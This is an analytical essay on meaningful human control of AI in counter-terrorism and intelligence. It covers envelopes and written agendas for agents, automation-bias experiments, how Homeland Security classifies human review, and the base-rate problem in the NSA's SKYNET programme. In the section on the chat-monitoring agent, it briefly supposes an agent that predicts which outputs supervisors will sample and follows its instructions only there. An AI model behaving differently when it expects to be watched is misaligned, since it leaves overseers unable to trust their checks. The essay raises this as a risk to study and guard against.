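Their conditions do not guarantee good aims. On their account, a commander who carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon he knows can't comply with the laws of war is in control of the weapon and guilty. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, objects that a system should track the reasons that really count, not the ones that motivate the people in charge. These can differ when people are mistaken. Someone who carries an umbrella because they wrongly expect rain has a motive but no good reason. Similarly, a minister might use a model to look for people who suddenly close their bank accounts, in the honest but false belief that bombers usually do so. The model could find exactly the people the minister wanted and still fail Veluwenkamp's test.

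Veluwenkamp argues that the underlying theory of responsibility must be about good reasons, because manipulated people act on their own beliefs and desires but are not in control. This is a fair reading of the theory, but it would make every mistaken policy a loss of control, which might give the minister an excuse. It seems better to say that the minister controls the model and must answer for a bad purpose. On either view, a purpose set in advance can still be bad.

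### The envelope

Robbins borrows a more practical method from robotics, where a robot's envelope is the three-dimensional space it can reach. The philosopher Luciano Floridi used the idea to explain why some machines succeed. A dishwasher works because it does a simple job inside a closed box that suits its limited abilities. A humanoid robot washing dishes at a sink would constantly face new situations, and might mistake a tablet computer for a plate and scrub it.

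Floridi used the idea of an envelope to explain when machines work well. Robbins argues that an envelope also determines when an opaque machine is acceptable. Even if people don't know how the machine reaches an output, they can know enough about everything around that process to decide where to use it.

The envelope has five elements: the training data, the possible inputs, the possible outputs, the function and the boundaries. The training data affect what a system can recognise. For example, a model that learned to recognise terrorists' phone activity from al-Qaeda and Islamic State may not recognise that of far-right extremists. Boundaries are the situations a system should encounter, and inputs are the data it receives in them. People can understand the inputs to a money-laundering detector that receives only one bank's transactions. If the bank also connected its cameras and its customers'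 emails and social media posts, the inputs could combine in so many ways that anyone would struggle to control the output.

A safe choice for one element can make up for uncertainty about another. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, could receive every security camera feed in the world and its only output would still be a legal move. Robbins would accept a poorly understood machine for blowing up roadside bombs if people stayed well away from it. But a model that searched social media for people at risk of radicalisation would combine almost unlimited inputs with an output that could lead to intrusive surveillance. Robbins holds that nobody should use a machine that cannot be given a suitable envelope.

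An envelope can be objectionable. Floridi worried that people would have to adapt to the environments that machines need. For instance, an agency that wanted cleaner data could press for a law requiring everyone to register their phones and chat accounts under their real names. The models might then work better, but people with good reasons to stay anonymous could lose their anonymity.

The envelope also does not determine which functions are acceptable. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, try to make that question part of the design. They start from the operational design domain, a concept carmakers use for the set of conditions in which an automated car can drive itself. They add a moral domain, which covers what a system ought to do as well as what it can do. A hammer can be used to injure someone, but that use is not acceptable. Similarly,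 inferring an illness from someone's messages might be an unacceptable use of a model, even if the model were always right.

### An agent that reads intercepted chats

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, analyse a case that suits the envelope well, although they use a different method, which comes from safety engineering. Analysts map who gives commands in a system and who receives feedback, then look for ways each link could fail.

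In their hypothetical case, a national intelligence agency obtains lawful access to the chat groups of several people it suspects of wanting to commit terrorism. An AI agent reads the chats and flags any bomb threat to an intelligence officer. It can also use the internet, news feeds and the agency's other intelligence to understand context and euphemisms. The table shows the envelope for this agent. The case specifies no training data, so that entry is invented.

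| Element | In the chat-monitoring case | What a supervisor can tell from it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Suppose old chats about bombings, in English and Arabic | The agent needs testing on other languages and newer slang | Which features of the old chats it relies on |
| Inputs | The suspects' chats, the internet, news and other intelligence | Where the material behind a flag could have come from | Which combination of items led to a particular flag |
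| Outputs | A flag to an officer, or no flag | The agent should not arrest anyone or add anyone to a list | What officers will do with the flag |
| Function | To detect when someone is planning a bombing | Silence about a planned shooting is not a malfunction | How many bomb plots it misses |
| Boundaries | The suspects' chat groups | It should not monitor anyone else's chats | How far the other data sources take it beyond those groups |

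A supervisor can use the envelope to work out what to test, which uses would need a fresh decision, and the worst result each output could have. Robbins identifies the worst result for a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. If it misses a cardiac arrest, the caller is no worse off than without the program. The chat agent is riskier because it does a job that an intelligence officer would once have done. If it misses a plot, there may be nobody else reading the chat to catch it.

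The agent's wide access is the weakest part of this envelope. The agent has one narrow function and two simple outputs, but its inputs are almost unlimited. A supervisor asking why a chat about fertiliser produced a flag might have to consider the chat, that morning's news and an old report about the writer's cousin.

In addition to relying on the envelope, the supervisors in the case read samples of flagged and unflagged chats and compare the flags with threats they learn about elsewhere. If the agent performs badly, they can change its instructions, add or exclude particular terms, or have officers screen its flags more carefully.

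Sampling reveals false alarms much more easily than missed plots. Suppose five of 100,000 unflagged chats discuss real plots. Supervisors who read 500 of the chats at random would have only about a 2.5% chance of finding at least one of the five. For a 50% chance, they would have to read about 13,000.

Barrett and colleagues also describe failures that could occur even if the envelope looked sound on paper. Adding one keyword to the instructions might change how the agent treats everything else. Plotters might adopt new code words while an update is waiting for approval. An agent trained to value privacy highly might not flag chats that would identify someone. An agent that could predict which chats the supervisors would sample might follow its instructions only in those. The analysis does not estimate how likely any of these hypothetical scenarios is. But they show that even a complete description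 of a system can become inaccurate once people start using the system, so someone must keep checking the description against what the system does.

### Control with nobody supervising

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, goes further than Robbins and argues that limits set before use can provide meaningful control even when nobody supervises the system. The argument is about weapons. Wood objects that the campaigners' demand for control over individual attacks is a disguised ban, because it would rule out anti-missile systems that armed forces have used for years and that often react without a human in or on the loop.

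Wood gives the example of a thermostat set to 72°F. It adjusts the heating all day without supervision, but whoever set it controls the temperature. If a colleague who falls ill in cold rooms visits, the thermostat will not respond to that reason for more heat. Wood says that a host who forgets to raise the setting has failed in a duty but has not lost control, and concludes that the tracking condition is too strict.

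Wood's disagreement with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven is narrower than it looks. They also accept that people can control a system from a distance, and that future autonomous weapons might be under control if armed forces confined them to suitable operations. The main difference is that Wood does not expect the machine itself to respond to moral reasons. The people who use it must consider those reasons when they set its limits.

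Wood argues that people need to be in the policy loop, where they set the rules a weapon follows, but can be absent from the firing loop, where the weapon carries them out. People can limit a weapon in advance through its hardware, the place and time of its use, and its target settings. A weapon with a range of five miles, for example, cannot attack a city fifty miles away. If an anti-tank weapon can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers, a commander can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or use it only at night, when farmers are in bed. The commander can also require several sensors to agree before it fires.

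These limits narrow the possible results without making them certain. A soldier who throws a grenade controls it without controlling where each fragment lands. Wood still requires competence, meaning users must know a system well enough to foresee roughly what it will do. Wood also excludes systems that keep learning in the field, since they could change after someone sets their limits.

This leads to a distinction between systems that extend a person's will and systems to which a person offloads it. If a commander decides to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square and a weapon does so, the weapon extends the commander's will. A person offloads their will when they defer to a machine's recommendation. Wood's standard example is decision-support software, which analyses large amounts of intelligence and may suggest targets. A human may approve every strike it suggests and still control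 nothing, because the judgement came from the machine. Wood allows that good design and training could prevent this. But on this view, an unsupervised weapon with tight limits can be under better human control than a recommendation tool whose every output a person must approve.

### From weapons to intelligence

That should worry intelligence agencies, since most of their tools produce recommendations or something close to them. But the chat agent fits both of Wood's descriptions, because it can extend one person's will and replace another's. The officer who wrote its instructions decided beforehand to look for bomb plots in certain groups, and the agent extends that decision to more messages than the officer could read. A colleague who receives a flag at 3 a.m. and requests surveillance because the agent is usually right has offloaded a judgement to it.

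Wood considers the objection that an officer who sets the parameters of a decision-support tool is doing much the same as a commander who launches an autonomous weapon. Wood replies that the two differ in kind, because the commander must think through the whole engagement in advance, whereas users of the tool receive a recommendation before they have formed a view. This is surely a difference in how people tend to work more than in the machines. An agency could make the officer who sets up the chat agent decide beforehand what evidence counts, what a flag permits and who must check it, and a careless commander could launch a weapon without thinking the engagement through.

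Limits on time and place are harder to transfer. A weapon that switches itself off after an hour can do no further damage, but a flag stays in a file after the agent has stopped. Months later, someone may combine it with a travel record, pass it to another service or use it to train another model. Limits on where the agent looks do not prevent this. To achieve something like the one-hour limit, the agency would have to restrict the flag too, perhaps by deleting it after thirty days unless an officer had confirmed it against the original chat.

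Bomb plots are also less definite things to search for than physical objects. Sensors can establish that an object is large, loud and made of metal. But people joke, boast and fantasise about bombs, and flagging such talk as planning comes close to an evaluative output.

*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) may offer a better model for intelligence, because it adapts tracking and tracing to science, where people use models to produce knowledge. Tracing requires that people be able to understand a system's behaviour by the standards of their own discipline. In intelligence work, that could mean that an officer assesses a flag much like an informant's report, by asking what evidence supports it and what else could explain it. Knowing that the agent had stayed within its limits would not be enough.

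Wood also assumes that the states and companies involved act in good faith, or at least try to obey the law. Otherwise, Wood argues, no rules would matter and discussing control would be pointless. But rules can still help when some people act in bad faith. A bank can't assume that every clerk is honest, but it can protect a vault by requiring two keys. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether an intelligence agency is acting in good faith. And people acting in good faith can still break a limit. An officer who wants to prevent an attack might decide that "bomb threats" include a protest group's talk of smoke flares.

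### Written purposes and technical limits

A written purpose defines what people may do with a system, while a technical limit stops the system from opening certain data or taking certain actions, whatever its users want. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) explains why AI agents need both. If people approved every step, there would be little point in using an agent, but if they only reviewed the overall pattern afterwards, some harm would already have happened.

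One proposed solution is for the person in charge to write an agenda before the agent starts. It states the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, which values should guide it in situations the rules don't cover, and when it must hand a decision to a person. The agenda alone only expresses an intention, so something must also make the agent follow it, such as training, restrictions built into the agent, or outside barriers like a closed computing environment.

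The table gives invented examples of both kinds of limit for the chat agent.

| Aim | Written rule | Technical limit | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor only the suspects' groups | The instructions name the groups | The agent's account cannot open other chats | Innocent members of those groups lose their privacy |
| Report only bomb threats | The instructions state the function | The agent can send only a flag and a link to the chat | An officer follows the link for another reason |
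| Stop after three months | The authorisation has an end date | The account expires on that date | Old flags survive in other files |
| Keep flags off watch lists | A policy forbids the transfer | The two systems have no connection | Someone copies a name by hand |

Technical limits work well for controlling what officers can access and do, but poorly for controlling their reasons. They can't detect whether an officer who opens a flagged chat is looking for evidence of a bomb plot or for gossip about a neighbour. A written rule can cover the officer's reasons, and it gives inspectors a standard for judging what the officer did, but it depends on people obeying it. A technical limit also binds people who act in bad faith, as long as they can't change the settings. The unit that wants more flags should therefore not be able to loosen the limits by itself.

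An agent's written function and its access can also fail to match. In the chat-monitoring case, the written function covers only bomb threats, but the agent can reach the internet and the agency's other intelligence. The agency could keep the wording and limit the agent's access to the intercepted chats and a news feed. The agent would probably miss some euphemisms, but its supervisors would find it much easier to work out why it raised a flag.

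Limits that are too rigid can lead to deaths. Suppose one of the groups starts planning a shooting, but the agent is allowed to report only bombs. Under an escalation rule like the one Baum and colleagues propose, the agent could send any apparent threat to life to a named officer, who would decide whether the law allowed anyone to read further. This would be more precise than widening the purpose to "any crime", which would justify reading almost anything.

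Even a well-enforced agenda needs revision. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that manages a senior researcher's correspondence. It declines each meeting for a sensible reason, such as a full diary, but after a week most of the people it has turned away are students who need supervision. The researcher cares about mentoring and would never have approved that pattern. Each of the chat agent's flags might likewise be defensible, even if almost all of them fell on one religious community. No single flag would cross a limit, so the supervisors would have to look at the flags together and then change the instructions.

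### Whether control requires a fixed purpose

A fixed purpose is not enough for control. Suppose an agency authorises the chat agent only to detect bomb plots, enforces this technically and never changes it. Nearly all the plotters in the agent's training data wrote in one dialect, and the agent now flags people largely because they use that dialect. The developers suspect this but do not think they are responsible for how the agency uses the agent. The officer in charge accepts responsibility but does not know about the problem. The agent therefore fails both tracking and tracing despite its fixed purpose. Robbins does not claim that an envelope is enough either. He also sets rules about which tasks to delegate and wants agencies to obtain the training data properly.

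Robbins treats the envelope, which includes a known function, as necessary for meaningful human control, but this is too strong as a general claim. Suppose a linguist uses a general-purpose model to translate one message, put the dates from another into a table and suggest meanings for an odd word in a third. Nobody listed these tasks in advance, but the linguist can read the originals, rejects whatever is wrong and answers for the result, which is all that meaningful human control requires. Robbins could reply that each task had a purpose by the time the linguist began it. That is true, but the linguist chose each purpose at that moment for a single use, and the agency had not fixed the system's function beforehand.

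The linguist can manage without a fixed purpose because everything is checked before it leaves the desk. When a system's output isn't checked that way, someone has to fix its purpose before it starts, because the limits set beforehand are the only direction it gets. If an agent reads 50,000 chats overnight, for example, its flags are already in the files by morning, and nobody has read the chats it didn't flag.

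## Whether human reviewers can correct the machine

A linguist who checks every translation against the original can safely use a model for tasks that nobody listed in advance. Many rules apply the same idea to whole agencies by allowing a wide range of purposes as long as a person makes the final decision. This assumes that the person will usually notice when the model is wrong. Experiments can measure how often people notice, and the rate depends heavily on what the model produces.

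### The case for leaving the decision to a person

Reviewers can draw on facts that the model never received. Suppose the arms-smuggling tool flags a message about forty crates for Saturday. An analyst who has followed the sender for two years may know that he has ordered soft drinks for his daughter's wedding that day. Nobody could have put every such fact into the tool when the agency bought it. This argument is strongest for general-purpose models, because a person can adapt to each new use, while a written limit covers only the uses somebody foresaw.

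A person can also answer for the result. If an agency puts the wrong man on a watch list, an inspector can ask the analyst for reasons and a court can judge them. People can refuse to cooperate as well. An official who wants to monitor a peaceful protest group needs approval from every analyst who reviews a file, and any of them could object or tell an inspector. With a fully automated system, the official would need only the few people who control its settings.

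Responsibility and the power to refuse have some value even if reviewers catch few mistakes, but reviewers' knowledge of context improves decisions only if they use it to correct the model.

Even good reviewers can correct only the mistakes they see. In the earlier plane-ticket example, a model with a low cut-off flagged 60 of 1,000 passengers, of whom 18 were terrorists and 42 were innocent. Suppose reviewers clear 80% of these innocent passengers and mistakenly clear 10% of the terrorists. This spares 34 innocent people and leaves about 24 people under suspicion, 16 of them terrorists, so precision rises from 30% to about 67%. But recall falls from 90% to about 80% because the reviewers clear two terrorists, and they can't make up for this because they never see the two terrorists the model did not flag.

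### How people misjudge a machine's output

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, leads people to make errors of commission, in which they act on a wrong output such as a false flag, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. An organisational habit of defaulting to the automatic settings made the accidents more likely.

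Confirmation bias starts with a person's own belief. An analyst who believes a shopkeeper is smuggling arms looks for messages that support that belief and explains away the rest, with or without a model. A low smuggling score from a model might even lead the analyst to reconsider.

People under stress may also interpret ambiguous events to fit a story they expect. US Navy investigators called this "scenario fulfillment" after the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output. Automation bias cannot explain why the crew overruled a correct machine. Researchers call the tendency to reject reliable machine advice "algorithm aversion".

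These biases need different remedies. Hiding a model's score until the analyst has formed a view should reduce automation bias, but it would do nothing about a view formed from prejudice. Telling reviewers to trust machines less might have prevented the Patriot accidents, but it would make another error like the one aboard the Vincennes more likely.

### What experiments have found

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly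 varied whether the recommendation was right.

Participants with moderate familiarity with AI were the most likely to change their answers after receiving its advice. They did so 29% of the time, compared with about 19% for the least familiar participants and 22% for the most familiar. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how much they know.

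These percentages include sensible changes as well as mistakes, so they measure how willing participants were to follow AI more than how often they erred. Participants changed their answers most often when the advice came from a human analyst with extensive training, so some of what looks like automation bias may be ordinary deference to anyone who sounds qualified.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier participants of similar age who had also attended university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a careful look at the picture was enough to find the right answer.

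| Result | Matched members of the public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed answer to follow wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not change answer after correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The first two percentages in each column are shares of all rounds, including those in which the advice was right. The last row better shows how people cope with a faulty model. Its figures are statistical estimates adjusted for age, sex, AI background, attitudes to AI and practice scores. By these estimates, the cadets resisted wrong advice more than nine times out of ten.

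Kahn and colleagues count the figure of about 45% as algorithm aversion, but it probably includes many people who had nothing to change because their first answer was already right. The advice was right in roughly half the rounds, so if the figure covered only real rejections, participants would have rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations. The researchers accept that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

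Training could plausibly explain the cadets' better results, since West Point teaches them about both AI and high-stakes decisions. The study does not prove this, because the researchers did not train some cadets and leave others untrained. The cadets also took the test three years after the public, when AI was more familiar, and their result is based on only 20 mistakes. One finding does suggest good judgement. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested as when they read that testing was still under way. The matched members of the public changed their answers about equally often in both cases.

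Neither experiment measured errors of omission, because participants had no chance to act without a recommendation. They therefore provide little evidence about an analyst who reads only what a triage tool flags. Both experiments also lasted a few minutes, while an analyst may review flags all day for years.

### When review is likely to work

The participants had several advantages that real reviewers may lack, the most important being that they could check the advice against the picture. In the nine-country study, people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time or hid more of the aircraft. Because the harder rounds changed both time and evidence, the result does not show which mattered more. Kahn and colleagues also cite research in which the best designs made people verify a system's output themselves. In that research,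 explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust.

Participants also gave their own answer before they saw the advice. No group saw the advice first, so the experiments cannot show how much this helped, but it is a sensible precaution. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that arrests and deports people, handles tips from the public in the opposite order. According to *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in the Department of Homeland Security's public inventory of AI systems, a language model summarises each tip so that analysts can understand it before they read the details. This saves time, but an analyst who first reads "armed man at this address" may then see a threat in a tip that is really a noise complaint about a neighbour with a hunting licence.

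A more accurate model can make its reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 research review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. If a tool has been right 500 times in a row, its reviewer has little reason to look hard at the next case. The agency may still make fewer mistakes overall, because the model makes fewer, but it should not expect the reviewer to catch most of those that remain.

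### How Homeland Security counts human review

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE and the border agency, publishes an inventory of its AI uses, a rare public record of how a security department relies on human reviewers. The inventory leaves out the department's intelligence units and national security systems, which have separate rules. The rest of the department must follow a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, which kept much of a Biden administration policy.

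As in the 2024 framework for national security systems, an AI use is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. The duties are also similar, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) lists a way for people to appeal among them. Officials must presume that uses in areas such as law enforcement are high-impact, but the department's chief AI officer can decide otherwise.

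The department has used that power often. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the department listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 as presumed high-impact but "determined not" to be. For most of the 46, the department said the tool only supports a decision.

The practice began before the current administration. Hysen (2024), then the department's chief AI officer, explained it in *AI at DHS* using the example of surveillance towers along the border. The towers' AI distinguishes people from objects of similar shape, and agents look at every image alert before deciding whether to act. Hysen concluded that the AI was not a principal basis for any decision affecting someone's rights. He said he would have decided differently if the model had predicted whether a person belonged to a smuggling group, or if its alerts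 had sent out agents without human review. He still told the border agency to take the high-impact precautions because of public interest in the towers.

Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls this reliance on review a fallacy. Froude, a research analyst at the legal group Democracy Forward who was writing in a personal capacity, argues that people cannot review an output independently of its influence because they cannot unsee it. The system also selects what to show them. Agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so in Froude's view the towers' alerts are the main basis for deciding where to send armed officers, and even an encounter that does not end in arrest can seriously affect a migrant.

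Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* had made a similar objection in early 2025. It adds that "a principal basis" need only be an important factor in a decision, not the main one. The memorandum does give the department some support. Under a footnote quoted in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, from OPM, the government's personnel office, AI can be part of a high-impact process without itself being high-impact. But that footnote does not make human review enough to exempt a tool.

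Froude is right about the towers, at least on the ordinary meaning of the words. An agent who looks at the image can reject a false alert caused by a cow. If the image shows a person, though, the review adds little, and the alert is still the reason officers set out. Froude's general claim, however, is too strong. Participants in the aircraft experiments mostly kept their own answers when they saw wrong advice, although they had formed those answers first and could still look at the picture.

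The department's reasoning is harder to assess for ELITE, a tool that ICE bought from the data company Palantir and has used since June 2025. DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* describes a language model that extracts addresses from documents such as warrants and criminal records. Officers check the results and decide which leads to pursue, so the department does not consider the tool high-impact. If the tool does nothing else, an officer can check each address against its source document. But Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest* reports that ELITE relies on "confidence scores", and an officer can't verify a probability by rereading the source document.

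The disagreement is partly about which purpose counts. The department classifies ELITE by its function, extracting an address, while critics look at what officers use the address for, which is finding someone they may arrest and deport. A mistake in this seemingly clerical task can send officers to the wrong family's home.

The department also treats human review inconsistently. DHS's *Open Source and Social Media Analysis* describes a border agency tool that searches online posts for possible threats. Officers review its results manually and do not use them as the only basis for action, yet the department classes it as high-impact. In its July 2026 update, the department raised one airport screening tool to high-impact status. It also removed that status from a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the safety information it had published.

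High-impact status does not guarantee that anyone has taken the precautions. ICE's face recognition app, Mobile Fortify, is classed as high-impact, but FedScoop found in January that ICE had been using it since May 2025 without completing an impact assessment or setting up an appeal process. MeriTalk quotes the department as saying that ICE "did not train, test, or evaluate" the app's models, so officers were checking results from a system their own agency had not tested.

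### What a reviewer can check

The department's tools also differ in whether anyone can check their outputs. The table compares six of them.

| Tool | What it gives staff | DHS's classification | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance towers | An alert that a person is present | Not high-impact | The image, but not anyone the tower missed |
| ELITE | Addresses from records | Not high-impact | The record, though the person may have moved |
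| Tip processing | A summary of each tip | Not high-impact | The full tip |
| Social media analysis | Posts that may indicate a threat | High-impact | The posts, but people may disagree about what counts as a threat |
| Live translation | A translation of what someone says | High-impact | The original words, if the reviewer knows the language |
| Hurricane Score | A score from 1 to 5 for the risk that someone will abscond | High-impact until ICE retired it | The facts behind the score, but not whether the score is right |

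Even a translation can be hard to check. ICE uses its live translation tool in immigration interviews, presumably because the officer does not speak the language. If the tool turns "I am afraid to go back" into "I do not want to go back", the officer has no way of noticing, and the person being interviewed may not notice either. A recording would let a linguist check the translation later, but someone has to actually do this, ideally before anyone decides the case.

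A reviewer can do much less with a risk score, such as the Hurricane Score, which ICE introduced in 2019 and had retired by July 2026. It estimated how likely a migrant was to disappear while under ICE's supervision, using factors such as past violations, time in the programme and whether the person had a travel document. An officer could correct the number of violations if it was wrong. But if the record was accurate and the score was 4, no document could show the officer that it should have been 2.

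The officer would not learn much from the outcome either. A high score could lead to closer supervision, and if the person then kept every appointment, that might mean the score was wrong or that the supervision worked. Still, analysts could test the Hurricane Score over many cases because it predicted an event, unlike the purely evaluative outputs that Robbins objects to.

The department did run such a test. Hysen's review treated the score as affecting people's rights, even though it was only one of many factors officers considered, and found that ICE had not tested it enough for bias. Staff then compared scores with who had actually absconded, and found that the score's accuracy did not vary meaningfully by age, gender or nationality. No officer reviewing one file at a time could have found this out, because it took access to thousands of files and a duty to look.

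### Ben Green's objection

In a 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green, an American scholar of government algorithms, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee these algorithms. Based on research into how people use such tools, Green argued that people cannot provide the oversight the policies require.

Green also argues that these policies themselves cause harm by making flawed tools look acceptable. Officials who would never let software decide whom to detain may accept the same software once an officer signs each decision. If the software then selects the wrong people, the agency and the supplier can blame the officer, who had little chance of catching the mistake.

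Green wants institutions to take over much of the work that policies now give to individual reviewers. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and provide evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then have a say through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the tool. Like Robbins, Green would first settle which tasks algorithms should be used for, but he would use evidence to decide which kinds of human review are good enough.

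The DHS classifications strengthen this objection. The department cites human review as a reason the duties for high-impact systems do not apply, yet those duties include the testing and training that would help show whether the review works.

Defenders of human review can point to the West Point results, which are better than Green's argument would suggest. The cadets rarely followed wrong advice, so people can resist a faulty machine in some conditions. But the cadets could see the aircraft, so the results support review of outputs like the towers' images more than review of risk scores.

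A more practical reply to Green is that a weak reviewer is better than none, because an officer who catches only one false flag in ten still spares some innocent people. Whether this reply succeeds depends on what the agency would have done without the officer. If it would have used the tool anyway, the officer is a small improvement. If it adopted the tool only because an officer would sign each decision, the promise of review has exposed people to mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

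Green's standard may also seem unfairly strict about software. Before a computer program took over the calculation, ICE staff used paper forms to assess whether someone might flee, and an agency may not know how often its staff were wrong when they worked alone. Refusing a tool until somebody proves that its reviewers are effective could therefore preserve a worse process. The fairest test compares officers working with the tool to officers working without it, and an agency could run that test on old cases. Secret services cannot put their tools to a public vote, so inspectors or judges with security clearance would have to examine the results.

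An agency could easily produce some of this evidence by adding known mistakes to reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many they catch. A linguist can write a subtly wrong translation, and a technician can add a false alert with a picture of a cow. For a risk score, the agency could add a false entry to someone's record and see whether anyone notices. It could not add a wrong score to an accurate record, because nobody would know what the right score was.

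## Whether the tools can do what counter-terrorism asks of them

Even good reviewers cannot make a tool useful if nearly all its flags are wrong. This can easily happen in counter-terrorism, where an agency may want to find a few dangerous people among millions of harmless ones. A tool's usefulness depends heavily on how rare those people are in the group it searches, which the agency determines when it chooses what to use the tool for.

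### Why rarity matters so much

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on recall (*r*), the base rate (*b*) and the false positive rate (*f*), which is the share of innocent people that the tool flags.

A population of *N* people contains *bN* plotters, and the tool flags *rbN* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* people are innocent, and the tool flags *f*(1 − *b*)*N* of them. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags cancels out *N*:

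precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Suppose a country of 10 million people contains 100 plotters, and a tool has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 90 plotters and about 10,000 innocent people, so more than 99% of its flags are wrong. An official who hears "0.1% false positives" could easily assume that nearly all the flags are right.

Now suppose that instead of screening everyone, the agency uses the tool to rank 5,000 leads it already has from informants, tip-offs and earlier cases, and that these include the same 100 plotters. The innocent people among these leads resemble plotters more than the general public does, so the tool makes mistakes about a larger share of them.

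| | Screening everyone | Ranking existing leads |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Plotters among them | 100 | 100 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 5% |
| Plotters flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Innocent people flagged | About 10,000 | 245 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 27% |

The false positive rate is fifty times higher in the second case, but precision is thirty times better. However, somebody must first have found the leads, and if only 40 of the plotters were among them, the tool could not find the other 60.

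Human review helps less than one might expect when the tool screens everyone. If reviewers cleared 80% of the innocent people flagged and 10% of the plotters, about 2,000 innocent people and 81 plotters would remain, so only 4% of the remaining flags would be correct. For half of the tool's flags to be correct before review, its false positive rate would have to fall more than a hundredfold, to about nine in a million.

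### SKYNET

The best-known attempt at screening a population is an NSA programme to find couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of leaked agency slides from June 2012, describes how analysts started with seven phones that known couriers had used. They trained a model to find other phones with similar patterns of calls and travel, without looking at what anyone said, and ran it over about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan. According to The Intercept (2015), a related presentation lists signs such as frequent SIM swapping, overnight trips, and phones that only receive calls.

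To test the model, the analysts left out one courier phone at a time, trained on the others, and checked whether the model could pick out the left-out phone from 100,000 random ones. If they accepted missing half the couriers, the false positive rate was 0.18%. They then added training examples by searching the agency's own reports for the word "courier" and keeping phones with "interesting" travel patterns, and the rate fell to 0.008%.

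Across 55 million phones, a false-positive rate of 0.18% would produce 99,000 false flags, and a rate of 0.008% would produce 4,400. The slides don't include an estimate of how many couriers there were. If there were 200, the better version would flag 100 couriers' phones and 4,400 others, so about 2% of the flagged phones would belong to couriers.

Even these rates are uncertain, because they rest on so few phones. With only seven couriers to find, a model whose true detection rate was a quarter, or three quarters, could quite easily find about half of them, and 0.008% of 100,000 is just eight phones. The extra training data also slightly worsened another measure, how close to the top of the ranking the missing courier phones came.

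The analysts called their results preliminary but thought they were "on the right track", because 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already under surveillance. A random 500 would have included fewer than one on average. This shows that the model found phones that interested the NSA, but not that they belonged to couriers. The visible part of the list includes members of Pakistan's intelligence service and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist".

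The top-scoring phone among those that had travelled between Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. A slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda, which he "absolutely" denied. The label probably came from an earlier file, since The Intercept points out that Zaidan already had a watch-list number, though critics often treat it as the model's mistake. The model scored his phone's activity as similar to a courier's, which may well have been correct, since a reporter who covers al-Qaeda travels to the same places and has reason to be discreet.

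Sources disagree about how the NSA used the scores. Some press coverage in 2016 suggested that the programme might have led to thousands of innocent people being killed in drone strikes. SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people* quotes a security researcher, Jim Treinen, who thought it more likely that the algorithm only advised human analysts. Patrick Ball, a data scientist who works on human rights, told the magazine that the algorithm was good but that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative, and the testing inadequate. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* also says it is unlikely that the scores alone selected targets and more likely that they were one source among several, but that outsiders cannot know without more openness about the drone programme. The NSA declined to tell The Intercept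 how it used information about the people SKYNET identified.

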